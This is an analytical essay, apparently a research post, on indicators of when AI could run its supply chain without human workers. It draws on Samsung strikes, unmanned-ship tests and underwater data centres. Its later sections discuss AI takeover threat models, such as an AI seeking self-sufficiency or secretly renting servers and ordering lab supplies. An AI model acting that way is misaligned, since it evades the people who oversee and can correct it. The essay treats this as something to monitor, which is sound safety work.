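On the evidence so far, humanoids are a poor test on their own. Rivière and Denain found that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one for an industrial job. An arm on wheels that could enter an unfamiliar substation and make a repair would threaten the leverage of line crews as much as a robot with legs would. Ten thousand humanoids that each repeated one movement on an assembly line would do little to threaten it. Lee seems to be looking for a robot that can start a new job without engineers redesigning the workplace, and transfer tests measure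 that more directly than shipments do.

Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The number of humanoid robots has risen rapidly, but most are used for performances, teaching or data collection, so he has little reason to change his mind yet. Cotra said she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, but it hasn't so far.

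### Taking the people away

The most direct evidence would come from removal tests, in which people leave a site for a set time and investigators record how its output changes. Samsung's workers unintentionally ran something like this test on 23 April 2026, when many of them attended a protest over pay and then skipped the night shift. According to the union's figures in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026), output of memory chips fell by 18% that night, and output of chips made for other companies fell by 58%. Samsung declined to comment.

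Those are large losses for eight hours in an industry where people hardly touch the wafers. Perhaps machines stopped and nobody was there to restart them, or managers slowed the lines as a precaution. The gap between 18% and 58% could reflect different levels of automation or different numbers of absent workers. A proper test would record who was missing and why each machine stopped.

A much bigger test nearly followed when almost 45,000 Samsung workers planned to walk out for 18 days from 21 May (Fortune, 2026). The company began feeding fewer new wafers into some lines and arranging for essential staff (Financial News, 2026). A court ordered the union to maintain enough staff to prevent damage and keep the plants safe, according to AP's *Samsung’s union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management* (2026). So even if the strike had gone ahead, it wouldn't have shown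 what happens when everyone leaves.

All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* reported that output might need another two or three weeks to recover after the 18-day strike, so production could have been disrupted for 32 to 39 days. A removal test that ended on the day people came back would miss about half of the disruption.

Outside the chip industry, the US military deliberately tests whether machines can run without people. Congress requires the Navy to run the engine systems for large unmanned ships for 30 days with no human intervention, not even routine maintenance. Six systems had passed by December 2024 (Wilson, 2024, *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems*). DARPA, the military's research agency, has since sent to sea a ship called Defiant, which it hopes can run for up to a year without people.

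In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a data centre in a sealed container to the seabed, where nobody could reach the servers for two years. They failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*. Microsoft thought such data centres might run unattended for up to ten years.

Both projects show how long machines can run on their existing parts. They avoid repairs, which an AI population would have to carry out. Defiant can return to port for people to fix, and a server that fails on the seabed stays broken. Ordinary unmanned data centres can also go weeks or months without a visit, according to Data Center Knowledge, but people often run them remotely and still come to do maintenance.

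The harder test is whether robots can keep a site running after its parts start to fail. In Hokkaido, SoftBank (2025) is testing server racks designed for robots, and it eventually wants its data centres to run "without human intervention". Meta's robots aren't close to that. tbreak reports that they work slowly and need people to open doors and guide them between buildings, so a removal test there might fail as soon as a robot had to get through a closed door.

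### How long a test would have to last

A month without people proves less than it seems to. If faults that need a person happen at random, once every *m* days on average, then

Chance of no such fault in *T* days = e^(−T/m)

A site with one such fault every ten days would still have a 5% chance of getting through 30 days without any. A clean month therefore lets us rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that happen more often than once every ten days. Ruling out one fault a year would take three clean years at one site, or a clean month at 36 similar sites. Using 36 sites is quicker, but it wouldn't reveal parts that wear out after two years.

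Testing one site at a time would also miss problems that arise between sites. Suppose AI depends on 100 sites, and each has a 99% chance of getting through a month without human help. The chance that all of them do is 37%. Stockpiles would reduce the effect, since a fab can use the wafers it already has while a supplier is down. But if every site sends its broken robots to the same workshop, 100 separate successes would not show that the workshop could serve all the sites at once.

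### How long people could hold out

Usable leverage also depends on how long people can bear a stoppage, which nobody seems to have measured. Hospitals, banks and power companies could measure this by switching off their AI systems for a day, then for a week, and recording which services failed. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models for 19 days in June is a poor substitute for such a test, because customers could use other models.

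Governments could measure AI's reserves more easily, by requiring data centres to report how many days of fuel and months of spare parts they hold, much as banks report how much cash they have. If these reserves grew while hospitals became less able to work without AI, people would be losing usable leverage even if robots hadn't improved.

The amount an employer pays to avoid a strike is another clue. DW reported that the deal at Samsung made about 78,000 employees eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each this year, or about $29 billion if all of them received it. The union had estimated that a full strike would cause $13.5 billion to $20 billion in damage. The comparison is rough, because Samsung would have paid some bonuses anyway and a strike could also have lost it customers. But Samsung would have had little reason to pay so much if it could run its fabs without these workers. If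 settlements shrank while profits kept rising, that would suggest owners had found a way to replace workers.

### Which signs would come early

| When the sign would appear | Sign | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | Newcomers do expert repairs with an AI's guidance | None |
| Years before | Robots do unfamiliar jobs without retraining | Rare in February 2026 |
| Years before | Robots need little repair for each hour of work | No public figure |
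| Around the threshold | Fabs run for years with no people on site | Output fell by up to 58% in one night |
| Around the threshold | Robots make and fit their own spare parts | None |
| Too late | Most human jobs in the stack disappear | No count exists |
| Too late | A large strike has no effect | Strikes can still disrupt chip output |

Job losses would be a late sign, since AI could be self-sufficient while fabs were still hiring. A failed strike would be an even worse sign to rely on, since strikers would only learn they had lost their leverage when they tried to use it.

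Signs that appear only at the threshold may also come too late, because people can lose their usable leverage while machines still depend on them. A government that waited for a chip factory to run without people might act years too late. It would do better to act when robots start doing unfamiliar jobs, even though some of these signs would be false alarms.

### Who is watching

Epoch AI and Metaculus launched a series of questions on robots in 2026, and the page of the forecaster exmateriae shows the estimates as of early December. Sixteen forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. Thirty-one gave an 80% chance that, before 2031, some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. Such a project would be a very visible early sign, since it would take years to produce its robots.

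In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, forecasters estimate how much American employment in this kind of manual work will differ from its 2025 level. This question comes closest to counting workers, but the figure covers the whole economy and would probably change late. None of these questions concerns how many people AI itself depends on.

No government appears to track that number either. The Navy's rule shows that a legislature can demand a removal test, but Congress's purpose was to find out whether ships were reliable enough to use. Among AI companies, the closest thing to monitoring is Anthropic's robot benchmark. Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but no company appears to have one for AI that can maintain its own hardware. For example, such a threshold might require independent inspectors once robots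 had kept a data centre running for a year.

### How the signs could mislead

Machines may become barely able to run a sector without people long before anyone finds out. Planned Obsolescence predicts this for AI research, and chip factory owners would have even less reason to hand over the work early, since a failed experiment could ruin months of wafers. The only tests might come during strikes, storms and epidemics, and even then employers would try to keep as many people at work as possible.

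The count of necessary workers would also become less certain as it fell. If output drops when a worker stays away, investigators can be confident that the worker is necessary, but they need to see a long absence without a drop before they can be confident that a worker is unnecessary. The count should therefore be given as a range, such as 3 million to 20 million people. The ambiguous period that Cotra expects would begin when the low end of the range is close to zero and the high end is still in the millions. Companies would probably quote whichever figure suited them, using the high one to reassure regulators worried about AI's independence and the low one to resist technicians' requests for a raise.

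Tiny self-replicating machines could make every indicator in the table useless, because fabs might still need all their technicians on the day an AI stopped needing fabs. To catch this, people would have to watch laboratories and the AI systems themselves. Planned Obsolescence suggests looking for signs that an AI is trying to become more self-sufficient, since an AI that tried to take over would also try to do this. An AI that secretly rented servers or ordered laboratory supplies would be much more worrying than one that had learned to replace a pump for its owner.

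Even with a perfect count, we wouldn't know whether people would use their leverage. Samsung's workers were well organised and won a great deal of money just by threatening to strike. But they were asking for a larger share of the profits from the AI boom, and they got it through a ten-year bonus scheme tied to performance, which gives them a strong reason to keep the fab running.
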